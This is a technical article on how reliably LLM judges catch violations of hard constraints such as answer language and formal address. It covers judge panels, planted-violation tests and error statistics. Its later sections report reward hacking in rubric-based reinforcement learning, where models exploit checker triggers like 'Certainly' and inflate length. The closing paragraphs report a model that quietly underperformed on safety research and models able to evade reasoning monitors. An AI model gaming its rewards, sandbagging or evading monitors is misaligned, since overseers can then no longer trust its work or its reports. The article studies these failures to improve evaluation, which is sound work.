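Suppose a panel of three different models judges each response, and each model misses 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4%. If they all miss the same violations, the vote still misses 20% and takes three times as many model calls as a single judge.

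Rao and Callison-Burch tested which of these is closer to the truth. They used errors made by Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts with graded criteria. The three language-model judges gave 252 verdicts on those 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

Some repetition is inevitable, because severe judges will often choose the same low mark. To allow for this, the researchers counted how often each judge gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human label. From these rates, they expected 50.3% of the verdicts to match. The pattern was similar for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, where 86.5% of verdicts repeated its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

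Some of these apparent errors may be disputed labels. Of the 72 cases that several people had rated, the raters disagreed on 62. But the pattern also appeared in yes-or-no judgments about health advice, where physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 cases. The judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts there, compared with about 10 expected by the same calculation.

In a cascade, a cheap judge handles every response and passes on only those it is uncertain about to a more expensive judge. The cheap judge's confident verdicts stand, so a cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge is confidently right about some cases that the expensive one gets wrong. There were few such cases when Jev went first. With the three inexpensive judges as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the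 researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off.

On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. But if the first judge confidently passes a response that violates a hard constraint, that response never reaches the second judge.

None of the panels that Rao and Callison-Burch tried was reliably more accurate than its best member. In *Autorubric*, a panel of three models from different companies gave the right label 57.1% of the time, while its strongest member was right 60.4% of the time. The other two members, which were right 51.0% and 19.4% of the time, could outvote it. Son and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that adding more large models to a panel improved it slightly but never made it as good as GPT-4o alone.

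A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. A word search for informal pronouns makes crude mistakes, but they are unlikely to be the ones a language model makes when a letter is otherwise polite and fluent.

### One response or two

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score each one, and the same may be true of automated judges. Son and colleagues planted one factual error in each of 54 good Korean answers. The errors ranged from a single changed word to a rewritten paragraph. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the altered answers one at a time, each detected only nine of the errors. Together they detected one of the 34 single-word changes.

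When the judges compared each altered answer with the original side by side, GPT-4o identified 26 of the errors and Claude 32. But GPT-4o gave an invented reason for its choice in 13 cases and Claude in 16. GPT-4o picked the right answer 36 times, so at least ten of its correct choices didn't rest on the error. Two reward models preferred the altered answer more often than the original.

Recent work also supports comparisons for a different purpose, telling models apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the highest reliability a single judge could reach on that task, however many test questions it graded. The limit was 0.986 for pairwise judging, 0.798 for an older scoring template and 0.623 for a generic pointwise rubric. The pairwise figure depends on showing each pair in both orders, because the response shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points.

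These gains may not extend to hard constraints. Son's pairs were identical except for the planted error, so the judge could locate it by comparing the two answers. Son and colleagues point out that such pairs are rare in practice. Two ordinary letters from a bank differ in almost every sentence, so the one informal verb is just one difference among many.

A judge has to compare a response with the requirement, and a second response may distract it from doing so. Even when both responses break the rule, the comparison produces a winner, and that choice may mean little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judges chose winners from pairs of responses whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. Many of those choices changed when the judges saw the same pair again.

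Irrelevant features also sway comparisons more easily than absolute judgments. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding features the judge favored, but that didn't improve the response, reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute judgments. An evaluator who needs a ranking can avoid most of these problems by checking each response against the constraints first, then comparing only the ones that comply.

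### A prompt for a register constraint

Suppose the bank's system prompt requires its Spanish chatbot to address customers formally throughout. The following prompt checks only that requirement.

```
Check whether the response meets the requirement below.
Do not judge its accuracy, helpfulness or general style.

REQUIREMENT
The response addresses the customer formally (as "usted") throughout.

To check whether a Spanish response addresses the customer formally or informally, the prompt should tell the judge to look at the pronouns, possessives and verbs that address the customer. Formal examples are "usted", "su contrato", "tiene" and "consulte", and informal examples are "tú", "tu contrato", "tienes" and "consulta". The verbs matter because Spanish often leaves out the pronoun. The prompt should also tell the judge to skip quotations and text that addresses somebody else, and to ignore anything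 the response says about its own compliance.

STEPS
1. Copy every phrase that addresses the customer, word for word.
   Label each one FORMAL, INFORMAL or UNCLEAR.
2. Give one verdict:
   BROKEN       at least one phrase is INFORMAL
   MET          at least one is FORMAL and none is INFORMAL
   CANNOT TELL  no phrase is FORMAL or INFORMAL

Return JSON with the fields "evidence" and "verdict", in that order.

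CONVERSATION, INCLUDING THE SYSTEM PROMPT
{conversation}

RESPONSE TO CHECK
{response}
```

Suppose the chatbot writes: "Usted paga la misma cuota cada mes. Si quieres amortizar antes, consulta tu contrato." ("You pay the same instalment every month. If you want to repay early, check your contract.") The judge should label *usted paga* as formal, and *quieres*, *consulta* and *tu contrato* as informal, then return BROKEN. A program that searched only for *usted* and *tú* would find *usted*, miss the informal forms, and pass the response.

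The judge gives evidence first so that it has to look for violations before reaching a verdict. The template in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the same order, with one call for each item and an explanation before a true-or-false answer. Exact quotations let a program confirm that each quoted phrase occurs in the response, which would expose invented evidence. The program can also work out the verdict from the labels and flag any reply in which the judge gave a different one. Neither check would reveal an informal phrase that the judge failed to copy.

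Some constraints need a different kind of evidence. If the answer must mention early repayment charges, the judge should quote the passage that mentions them. If there is no such passage, the answer breaks the constraint. For a banned topic, the judge should quote any passage that breaks the ban.

The word "throughout" in the requirement also matters. Lee and colleagues warn that yes-or-no answers work badly for long texts of uneven quality. Under the rule here, a single informal phrase breaks the constraint. An evaluator who wants to be more lenient about one slip can count the quoted phrases and apply a smaller deduction. A ban on slang needs its own question.

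The CANNOT TELL option covers responses such as "€1,250", which don't address the customer. Judges rarely use such an option, so an evaluator can't rely on it to catch every doubtful case. In the tests with one criterion per call, the three judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested each declined to answer between 12 and 29 times in 5,003 requests. The evaluator also has to decide what happens when a judge does use the option. *Autorubric* can skip the criterion, give it zero or partial credit, or count it as a failure. If the criterion is skipped, the response is scored as if the bank had never asked for formal address. For a constraint that acts as a gate, it is safer to send the response to a person.

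Adding a few graded examples to the prompt may help. In the same work, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. On a set of chatbot conversations, removing the examples made two judges slightly less accurate and a third slightly more accurate. The examples should include both compliant and non-compliant responses, because showing only compliant ones may lead the judge to treat violations as rare.

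## How to test a judge with planted violations

A judge can miss violations even when its checklist prompt looks thorough, and testing it on ordinary responses is slow. If 5% of a chatbot's answers break a constraint, a tester has to label about 2,000 answers to find 100 violations. It is quicker to plant violations, which means altering responses so that each breaks one known constraint. The tester then knows the correct verdict in advance.

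### Making the plants

1. Collect good responses and confirm by hand that they meet every constraint.
2. Copy each response and break one constraint in the copy, leaving the content alone.
3. Make another copy with a harmless change of about the same size.
4. Check that each edit did what it was supposed to do.
5. Shuffle all the versions and give them to the judge one at a time, using its normal prompt.
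6. Calculate sensitivity from the plants and specificity from the other versions, separately for each type of constraint.

For the bank's Spanish chatbot, the edits could look like this:

| Constraint | Planted violation | Harmless change | Check on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in Spanish | Translate the answer into English | Paraphrase it in Spanish | Language identification |
| Formal address | Change the *usted* forms to *tú* forms | Reword sentences but keep *usted* | A Spanish speaker reads it |
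| Required heading | Delete the heading | Reword the text below it | Text search |
| At most 200 words | Add sentences to reach 230 | Add a sentence but stay under 200 | Word count |

The harmless changes show whether the judge reacts to the violation or to any edit. They have to be harmless under the rubric in use. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) points out that new formatting shouldn't affect a score for factual faithfulness but may affect one for professionalism. If the original response already breaks some constraints, the harmless version should break the same ones. The rewriting prompt in *MCJudgeBench* (2026) therefore lists which constraints the response meets, partly meets and breaks, and includes an instruction to preserve each status.

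If the violation was planted by translating a response, the tester should also repeat the test with a request for English, because Yin suggests that translation can change which details a judge attends to.

A tester can also plant a violation by changing the request. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing judges, includes an edit that adds a requirement the existing response doesn't meet. For example, the tester could leave a good English answer untouched and add "Answer in Spanish" to the request. Because the response is the same with both requests, translation can't affect the judge's verdict.

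### The 2024 study and its miss rates

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write answers to 500 prompts and then plant 22 kinds of fault in them. Graduate students compared every faulty answer with its original and decided whether the faulty one deserved a lower score.

| Type of change | Altered answers | Examples |
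|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | Spelling mistakes, events in the wrong order |
| Facts | 483 | A wrong name, a missing fact |
| Following instructions | 379 | Ignored format, less than the user asked for |
| Reasoning | 494 | A calculation error, wrong units |
| Harmless | 516 | A paraphrase |

The judges worked in three set-ups. In the first, they scored answers one at a time, and a miss meant that the damaged answer scored no lower than its original. In the second, they compared the two answers, and a miss meant that the judge didn't choose the original. In the third, they scored the damaged answer with the original as a reference, and a miss meant that the damaged answer got full marks. GPT-4 Turbo missed 57% to 80% of the instruction violations in the first set-up, 59% to 83% in the second and 49% in the third.

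The 99 planted errors that break a required format are the closest to violations of a hard constraint. The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo handled them when it scored answers one at a time with five different prompts.

| What the prompt asked for or supplied | Format violations missed | Harmless changes that altered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 64% | 17% |
| Explanation and score | 58% | 29% |
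| Rubric | 74% | 4% |
| Named criterion | 75% | 4% |
| Named criterion and rubric | 76% | 3% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that the simpler prompts worked better, but the last column weakens that conclusion. With the second prompt, the judge lowered its score for about 42% of the format violations, but it also changed its score for 29% of the harmless edits. With the rubric, those figures were 26% and 4%, a wider gap than with the second prompt. The rubric prompts also used a scale from 1 to 3, which left no room for small deductions, and a scale from 1 to 5 improved detection slightly.

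The results for Llama 3 70B show even more clearly why a test needs harmless edits. When given a reference answer, the model missed only 5% of the instruction violations, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless versions, so its low miss rate reflects how rarely it gave full marks.

These judges are now old, and the test counted any drop in score as a catch, even if the response would still have passed.

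### Newer tests

Hassell and colleagues repeated the approach with newer judges. In one test, a planting model made each response break a format requirement it had previously met, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave each conversation an overall score from 1 to 10. The judge detected none of these violations, but it did much better when the planting model instead added a requirement to the request that the response didn't meet. The test covered one judge with one rubric, and it doesn't show how the judge would do if it had to give a separate verdict on format.

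*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) plants violations in simulated customer-service conversations by changing the agent's instructions. The agent follows the altered instructions, while the judge checks its replies against the correct ones. To avoid obvious violations, the researchers kept an altered instruction only if it changed the agent's reply and a compliance judge missed the violation. The final 318 conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

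GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, and GPT-4o caught 51% to 57%. These rates are well below the roughly 98% for single answers in SEQUOR, perhaps because the conversations were longer and the search targeted difficult violations.

If you select planted violations that a judge misses, some of them may not be violations at all, and the judge was right to pass them. Yang and colleagues give the example of changing "provide at most 3 options" to "provide at only 2 options". An agent that follows the new rule still complies with the old one. They told the model planting the violations to avoid such changes and had other models check the finished replies.

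### Broken plants and obvious plants

A faulty planted violation can produce a convincing but false result. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which judges chose between a true and a false answer. One judge was right 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap appeared with both 50 and 500 items, and an experiment that changed the model writing the answers seemed to confirm Ballı's explanation.

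The real cause was a setting that limited one model's output to five tokens, which cut its false Turkish answers down to a few words. The gap disappeared when Ballı raised the limit. Reading the answers revealed the problem, which none of the statistical checks had done.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating any results. Programs can check simple edits more thoroughly. To test this, Ballı took 50 sentences that were each supposed to have a number changed and deliberately left 20 of them unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20. The five edits in *BabelJudge* (2026), which include dropping the last sentences and altering digits, also follow fixed rules and work the same way in every language it covers.

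Planted violations that aren't real violations make a judge look worse than it is. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 errors that a model had planted in scientific papers and found that 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors. A perfect judge would pass those two and appear to miss 5% of the planted errors. Ludwick and Hsiao, who used Claude Opus 5 to design and write tests automatically, found that only 57% of the potential test cases were valid. Even when the planned edit suited the rubric, the rewritten text contained it only 71% of the time. Both percentages come from votes by GPT-5.2, without a human check.

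A valid plant may still be easier to catch than a natural violation. The AI reviewers in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real mistakes in scientific papers than on planted contradictions. Making each plant look realistic doesn't fully solve this. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of the model-written programs for students' work, but the model mostly produced clean, textbook errors that were less varied than the students' errors.

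Testers can plant violations of different sizes, from a whole answer in English to one informal verb in a formal letter, and report the judge's detection rate for each size separately. A single average would mostly reflect how many easy violations the tester included.

Planted violations seem more trustworthy for comparing judges than for estimating how many natural violations a judge catches. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges by their results on planted tests of factual faithfulness, and the order was close to their ranking on human-labelled errors (a rank correlation of 0.85). The correlation was only 0.10 for tests from *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which uses a fixed library of edits, so the result depends heavily on which violations are planted. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), planted defects and manual labels led to the same conclusions about which prompts and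 models worked best, but assessing false alarms still required people.

### Who writes the plants

The share of planted faults that a judge detects depends partly on which model writes them. When Hassell and colleagues switched the writer between Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, that share changed by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The rate at which harmless edits changed judges' verdicts differed by only 0.5 points.

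A judge from the same family as the writer might more easily detect the kinds of violation the writer tends to produce. It might also make the same mistakes as the writer about what counts as a violation. Hassell and colleagues couldn't test this, because none of their judges came from the same developer as either writer. Ludwick and Hsiao avoided the issue by leaving Opus 5 out of their ranking. A sensible precaution is to use at least two writers, neither from the judge's family, and a third model to check the planted violations.

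### Natural errors and the people who label them

*JuICE* (2026) tests judges on natural errors instead of planted ones. It contains 1,050 responses about everyday life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two language models marked passages that were culturally or linguistically wrong. One story set in Bangladesh, for example, put a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A marked passage entered the final set only if every person who reviewed it agreed it was an error.

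The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were errors, for an F1 of 0.51. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Missing cultural context was the hardest type of error for the six best judges to detect, and they caught 19% to 31% of cases. The judges had to locate subtle errors without a list of constraints, so these figures don't predict how often they would miss a stated language requirement.

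JuICE also shows how much people overlook. Human annotators identified an average of 2.26 errors per response, but the final set has about seven per response. The two models presumably found many of the others, and people accepted them only after seeing them marked. The human annotators in IF-RewardBench overlooked many violations too.

Planted violations avoid part of this problem because the tester knows where each one is. But the untouched responses may contain natural violations that nobody noticed, so people should review every untouched response that the judge flags before counting it as a false alarm.

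### How many plants a test needs

Suppose a judge catches 90 of 100 plants. Its sensitivity on similar plants could reasonably be somewhat higher or lower than 90%. The Wilson interval gives a range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of planted violations the judge caught, *n* is the number planted, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%.

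A judge that catches every planted violation may still miss others. If its true miss rate is *m*, it has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n* planted violations. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, so a judge that catches 100 out of 100 could still have a miss rate of about 3%.

| Plants | 95% interval if the judge catches 90% | Possible miss rate if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
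| 20 | 69.9–97.2% | about 14% |
| 50 | 78.6–95.7% | about 6% |
| 100 | 82.6–94.5% | about 3% |
| 400 | 86.7–92.6% | about 0.7% |

These numbers apply to each type of constraint separately. A test with 100 planted violations spread evenly over five types has only 20 of each, too few to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. The formulas also assume that the plants are independent. Five plants made from the same mortgage answer may all be easy or all be hard, so they provide less information about the judge than five plants made from different answers.

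### Estimating the true violation rate

Once testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the violation rate it reports. The judge flags real violations that it catches and compliant responses that it gets wrong:

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for automated judges:

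true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of responses. The estimated true violation rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.48, or 6.25%. In 1,000 responses, that means 62.5 violations. The judge catches about 31 of them and wrongly flags about 19 compliant responses.

The estimated violation rate depends heavily on specificity. If the 98% specificity was measured on 100 compliant responses, its Wilson interval is 93.0% to 99.4%. Varying specificity alone across that interval gives a true rate anywhere from zero to about 9%. With 1,000 compliant responses, the range narrows to 4.1–7.6%. A test therefore needs many compliant responses as well as many planted violations.

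Easy plants also distort the correction. If the judge catches 90% of the plants but only 50% of natural violations, a tester who uses the 90% will estimate a true violation rate of 3.4% instead of 6.25%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a judge that compared review comments, notes that it also assumes the judge's error rates are the same across all the material. The paper's confidence intervals allowed for uncertainty in both error rates and for differences between papers.

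According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With 20% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimated violation rate by 5.6 points. If the judge flags nothing, the estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer transactions, the judge reported no defects in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

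### Re-testing after a model change

Exam organisers can also mix papers with agreed scores into a rater's normal work, without telling the rater, to check whether the rater's marking is changing over time. An evaluator can check a judge in the same way by keeping a fixed set of responses and having the judge score them again whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes.

Sunkavalli measured how much a new model version can change the scores. The figures are average shifts on the Portuguese essays, in points out of 1,000.

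| Old and new version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

An evaluator who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without checking would have seen much lower scores on the same essays, as if the students' writing had got worse. The previous Sonnet update had made the judge more lenient, so the direction of the change wasn't predictable either.

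A fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The test compares both versions' scores for the same essay, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. If the differences between the two versions' scores had a standard deviation of 60 points, the standard error of the average difference would be about 13 points with 20 essays, too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably, but only 6 points with 100. Sunkavalli estimated these detection rates by repeatedly drawing small samples from the existing scores, in an exploratory analysis added after the main study.

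A judge can start missing violations of a hard constraint, such as response language, while its average score barely changes. The fixed set should include plants for each important constraint, and the evaluator should compare the old and new versions' verdicts on each plant. Suppose the old version caught 90 of 100 language plants and the new one catches 80, missing 12 that the old one caught and catching 2 that it missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the evaluator should investigate before using the new version.

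## What missed violations do to training, benchmarks and monitoring

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a judge or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the judge misses violations, the model may learn to commit more of them. A miss in a benchmark or monitor leaves the model unchanged but makes it appear to follow constraints more often than it does.

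### When breaking the constraint pays

Suppose a model writes better in English than in Spanish. When users ask for Spanish, its English answers average 0.9 for quality and its Spanish answers 0.8. If the judge ignores language, training favours the English answers.

Suppose a gate gives zero to every English answer it catches, and it catches a share *s* of them at random. An English answer then earns 0.9(1 − *s*) on average, which drops below 0.8 once *s* exceeds 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%.

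| Share of violations caught | Average reward, English answer | Average reward, Spanish answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.855 | 0.80 |
| 11.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.80 |

A gate can therefore miss most violations and still give compliance a higher average reward than breaking the constraint. It has to catch more violations if the model is much weaker in the required language. If the Spanish answers scored 0.45, the threshold catch rate would be 50%. False alarms also raise the threshold, because they lower the average reward for compliance.

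Deductions give a weaker incentive to follow the constraint than a gate does. If the judge deducts 0.2 for each violation it detects, it has to detect more than half of them for the English answers to score lower on average. If it deducts less than 0.1, the English answers score higher even when it detects every violation.

The training method also affects the threshold. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same request:

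advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If seven answers in a group of eight are in Spanish and score 0.8, and the gate misses an English answer that scores 0.9, the English answer's advantage is about +2.6. If the gate catches it and gives it a zero, its advantage is about −2.6. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lead of 0.1 count as much as a deficit of 0.8, so the gate would need to catch more than half of such answers for training to discourage them on average.

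That is an extreme case, because real Spanish answers wouldn't all score the same. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold would be about 25%. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, which brings the threshold back to 11%.

### Misses that a model can learn

The calculation assumes that the gate misses violations at random. Suppose instead that it catches every answer written entirely in English but misses every Spanish answer that ends with an English paragraph. If 90 of the first 100 violations are entirely in English and the other 10 are mixed, an audit before training finds a sensitivity of 90%. Training then discourages the English answers and rewards the mixed ones. Once all the remaining violations are mixed, the gate's sensitivity is zero.

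In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) took a checker that always graded arithmetic problems correctly and added random or systematic mistakes. Random mistakes slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Systematic mistakes could do much more damage.

In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". In another, it accepted any answer containing "python", and the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

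The outcome depended largely on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to accompany correct answers. English answers to Spanish requests could be common and otherwise good, so a model might easily learn to give them if a judge missed the violation, though Egashira and colleagues did not test this.

Some misses do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which faulty tests accepted some incorrect programs. This raised the model's training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems. A miss matters less if the model can't learn to produce the violation that earns the reward.

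### Language mixing and the rewards against it

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of training that ignored language. Its developers rewarded correct final answers and a required format, but not the use of one language. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, the text it writes before the final answer. The incentive was the same as under a judge that misses every language violation, although here the reward included no language requirement to miss.

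When training its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

In a test on a smaller model, language consistency declined as training continued without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

The team added this reward to the others, so a high score on one could offset a low score on another. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct answer with 60% of its reasoning in the target language gets 1.6 points, while an incorrect answer with all of its reasoning in that language gets 1.

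*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that some patterns of language switching were associated with higher odds of a correct answer. A reward for accuracy alone could reinforce those patterns, even if they don't cause the correct answers.

*Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, a small model trained with a reward for reasoning in the user's language. Its language consistency averaged 99% in the five training languages, compared with 0% without that reward.

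*AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) later tested M-Thinker with a measure that also checks individual lines and words. The table shows results on one mathematics benchmark for languages included in training.

| Model | Correct in at least one of four tries | Language score, lines and words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 62.0% | 0.3% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 69.5% | 0.1% |
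| AdaMame | 72.9% | 80.6% |

M-Thinker had become better at mathematics and apparently much worse at avoiding mixed text. However, the 99% and the 0.3% come from different test sets. The finer score is also the harmonic mean of a line score and a word score, which approaches zero if either one does, so most of M-Thinker's reasoning could still have been in the right language.

A coarse language check doesn't always lead to language mixing. AdaMame had the highest language score, even though its reward also assigns one language to the whole response. It first learned from reasoning written directly in each language, whereas M-Thinker's training also rewarded similarity to English reasoning. That difference may matter as much as the check. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) instead measures language at each step of the reasoning.

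### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly train models by rewarding responses that a judge says meet a list of criteria, a method known as rubrics as rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this taught a model to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria. They trained the same model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) and had three leading models review the results.

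Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just started giving credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if all three reviewers rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

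Under the weak judge, the medical model's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The judges gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or was just on the right topic. The proportions of these errors barely changed during training, so the model did not specialise in one kind of miss. A growing share of the credits went to criteria that the response had not met, which may partly be because the model was running out of criteria it could easily meet.

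Models also exploit some of a judge's weaknesses sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi add eight known biases to a judge. They report that models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

Length is a simpler example. Liu and colleagues trained one model separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the trained model's responses reached a cap of 4,000 characters, compared with about 4% before training. With GPT-4o-mini, 42.9% did, and adding a length penalty reduced that to 0.2% while the health score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. The long responses weren't violations because users hadn't set a length limit, but a model that tends to write this much would probably break such limits more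 often.

The same study improved results by ignoring responses on which two judges strongly disagreed. This method can't remove violations that both judges miss, a serious limitation because judges often make the same mistakes.

### How misses change a benchmark ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions in Spanish and a judge that gives each answer 1 to 3 points. Model A writes 30 excellent answers in English and 20 average ones in Spanish. Model B writes 20 excellent answers and 30 average ones, all in Spanish.

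| Model | Score without a language check | Score with wrong-language answers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 × 3 + 20 × 2 = 130 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| B | 20 × 3 + 30 × 2 = 120 | 120 |

Without the check, A ranks first, although 30 of its answers are useless to someone who reads only Spanish. If both models broke the requirement equally often, the check would lower both scores and might not change the ranking.

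When Chen and colleagues scored wrong-language answers as zero, the losses were similarly uneven and fell mostly on models tuned only on English. They report the average loss across six languages, which doesn't show how many models changed rank.

Without the check, tuning on English alone would have looked better than it was, compared with tuning on a small mixture of languages. The two methods had equally small budgets. After the check, the English-only models still had reasonable scores in Spanish and French, but most did very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The models tuned on the mixture held up much better across languages.

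Judges' scores are biased by language, so a single pass mark can distort comparisons even when every answer is in the right language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues also warn of this in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*.

### A safety test in ten languages

In January 2026, government institutes and offices from Asia, Africa, Europe, Australia and Canada published a joint test of model safety, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They gave two older open-weight models prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people then checked its verdicts.

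The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%). It was between 6.7% and 8.9% in Korean, French and Farsi.

The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user asked about using a lock of a named person's hair for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test required. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it for seeming to endorse and enable the test.

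The warning may have worked like the checklists in DriftBench, where models claimed to have met constraints they had broken. In both cases, the judge could mistake a sign of compliance in the response for actual compliance. The Cantonese annotators also found that the judge accepted responses that encouraged harmful ideas, as long as the responses gave no detailed steps.

The disagreement rates don't show how many unsafe responses the judge missed. Suppose people had rejected 250 of 1,000 Japanese responses as unsafe and disagreed with the judge on 189. If all 189 were misses, the judge caught only 24% of the unsafe responses. If 95 were misses and the rest false alarms, it caught 62%. The human labels were also uncertain because most languages had few annotators.

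Models in the exercise mixed languages in every language except English and French. The judge's task was to assess safety and relevance, so the exercise did not measure whether judges enforce a required language. The team recommends separate labels for mixed-language responses in future tests.

### From response constraints to an agent's rules

Suppose the bank replaces its chatbot with an agent that can move money, and forbids it to make transfers without the customer's approval. The agent can break this rule while doing everything else well. A monitor that gives the whole session one mark for competence could miss an unauthorised transfer, much as a judge that scores overall quality can give the English mortgage answer a 9.

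A well-designed monitor would ask specifically about unauthorised transfers, so results from overall judging may exaggerate the risk. But an agent's session may contain hundreds of steps, which makes a single violation harder to find than a whole answer in the wrong language. The customer-service conversations in CompliBench are a closer comparison, and GPT-5 caught roughly four out of five violating turns in them.

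It also matters for monitoring whether misses are random or systematic. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each unauthorised transfer, it has only a 0.03% chance of missing five in a row. But if it consistently overlooks one type of transfer, it could miss all five.

OpenAI has reported monitoring failures that probably have other causes. In November 2026, it wrote that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. Poor effort is harder to define than a broken constraint, because judging it requires an estimate of how well the model could have done. In an earlier safety overview of the model, OpenAI wrote that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, a finding that came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the models to do so.

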